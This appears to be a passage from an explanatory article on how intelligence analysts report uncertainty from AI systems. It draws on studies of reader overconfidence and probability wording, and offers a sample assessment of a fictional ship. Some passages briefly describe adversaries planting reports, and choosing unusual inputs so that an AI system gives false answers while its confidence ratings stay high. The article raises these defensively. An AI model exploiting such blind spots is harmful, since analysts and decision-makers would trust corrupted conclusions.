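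Readers' overconfidence makes the problem worse. In a 2025 study, Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared models' internal confidence with readers' trust in the answers, and found that readers generally overestimated the answers' accuracy. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, readers judged the answers' accuracy more reliably.

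The participants were not intelligence analysts, and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory considers it still unclear how analysts use the uncertainty information such models generate. Even an analyst who used it perfectly could be deceived, because a model that is well calibrated for honest reports could still assign 90 percent confidence to a conclusion based on three planted ones.

### What officials do with the figures

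Hughes and colleagues studied how British officials respond to uncertainty from AI systems. The study was for the Alan Turing Institute, and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, helped commission it. They spoke to 30 analysts and officials in interviews and focus groups, then gave 16 senior officials an exercise about a threat to an election, using results from a fictional but plausible AI system.

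The officials were much more sceptical of the AI results than they would usually be of other intelligence. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why, and they wanted other evidence before taking serious action. A minority asked for technical details, and those with technical knowledge led the discussion. One participant admitted knowing too little about AI to feel able to decide.

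These findings come from one exercise with invented material, and the officials may have been more careful than usual because they knew researchers were watching. They also knew from the start that AI had produced the results, unlike the officials in the Chinese ship case.

Hughes and colleagues made six recommendations:

- standard terms for AI-related uncertainty, and guidance on when to tell readers about AI use
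- plain assessments for everyone, with technical details on request
- a review of analysts' training needs
- basic training on AI for decision-makers
- short expert briefings before important decisions
- formal accreditation of AI systems

It is unclear how far the government has adopted them. The yardstick and confidence ratings, which predate the study, remain the British framework.

The study also proposed that analysts simplify technical information by reducing a model's many error measurements to two, its accuracy and its historic consistency, and combining those into a single "statistical confidence" rating. The rating would help them choose the likelihood term and write the confidence statement. It should work for ordinary error, but both measurements describe past performance, so an adversary who chooses an unusual case can make a system give a false answer while its rating stays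 excellent. Hughes and colleagues left attacks on AI systems for later research. A service that adopts the rating needs to report its deception check separately.

Experiments support printing the numerical range beside a probability word. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues gave 924 people statements that used the terms in Directive 203. Without an explanation, readers' interpretations matched the official ranges only 32 percent of the time on average. Putting the range in brackets after the term raised this to 66 percent. A table that readers could open in a separate window made little difference, so a key at the back of a report probably wouldn't help much.

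Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser found that national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. Some officials worry that precise numbers will have the opposite effect and make decision-makers reckless. However, when the participants made estimates themselves, using numbers increased overconfidence, especially among the least accurate.

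Friedman and Zeckhauser also divided analytic confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how much new information could change the judgement. Each part affected professionals' decisions differently. The third is often the most useful to a commander with a ship in view, because it shows whether waiting is worthwhile. The commander could not tell from "low confidence" alone that a sensor reading is due tomorrow.

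Showing officials the system's output directly is risky. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* describes a study of experts who showed people a model's picture of the future directly. This made the future look so certain that people no longer saw a need for expert guidance.

### A sample judgement

A report on Norvane could read as follows, using the figures from the red-team challenge before the sensor reading arrives.

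> There is a roughly even chance (about 45 percent) that Norvane's ship is carrying missile parts. Confidence in the basis for this judgement is low. The evidence comes from two source groups: a customs document, which a news item repeats, and an informant who relied on a dock worker. They appear independent, but Norvane's home government could have influenced both. The 45 percent leaves out a software match between the directors "Markov" and "Markoff", which depends on one unverified phone number. If they are the same man, the chance of missile parts rises to about 62 percent. Analysts put the chance that somebody planted the reports at about 31 percent, assuming a 5 percent chance of a planted story before the reports arrived. Assuming 1 percent instead would raise the chance of missile parts to 59 percent, and assuming 10 percent would lower it to 34. A positive reading from the road sensor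 would raise the chance of missile parts to about 93 percent, and a negative reading would lower it to about 15.

The report omits the original score of 96 percent because it would mislead most readers. Analysts who need the score can find it in a technical annex. The report instead gives the effect of the match, because the match would change the official term from "roughly even chance" to "likely".

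The obvious objection is that decision-makers won't read all this. One official told Hughes and colleagues that a report has failed if its readers need any skill to interpret it. If intelligence readers behave like the people in Steyvers's study, a long, careful explanation could also increase their trust in a weak conclusion.

But most of the sample can move to a second page. A commander who reads only the first and last paragraphs learns that the chance is about even, that the basis is weak and that one reading could nearly settle the matter. The paragraphs in between are for the commander's staff and for analysts who want to reuse the judgement. If the system stores the likelihood, the confidence rating and the source groups as separate fields, later summaries can include them even when a writer cuts the prose.

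Cutting caveats is also risky, because the analyst has to guess which one will matter. A standard warning that "adversaries may have manipulated some sources" would apply to almost every report, so it wouldn't help readers judge any of them. Alerts about old data had the same problem in Iran, where they marked so many of the targets. A caveat that names a particular phone number gives the reader something to check.
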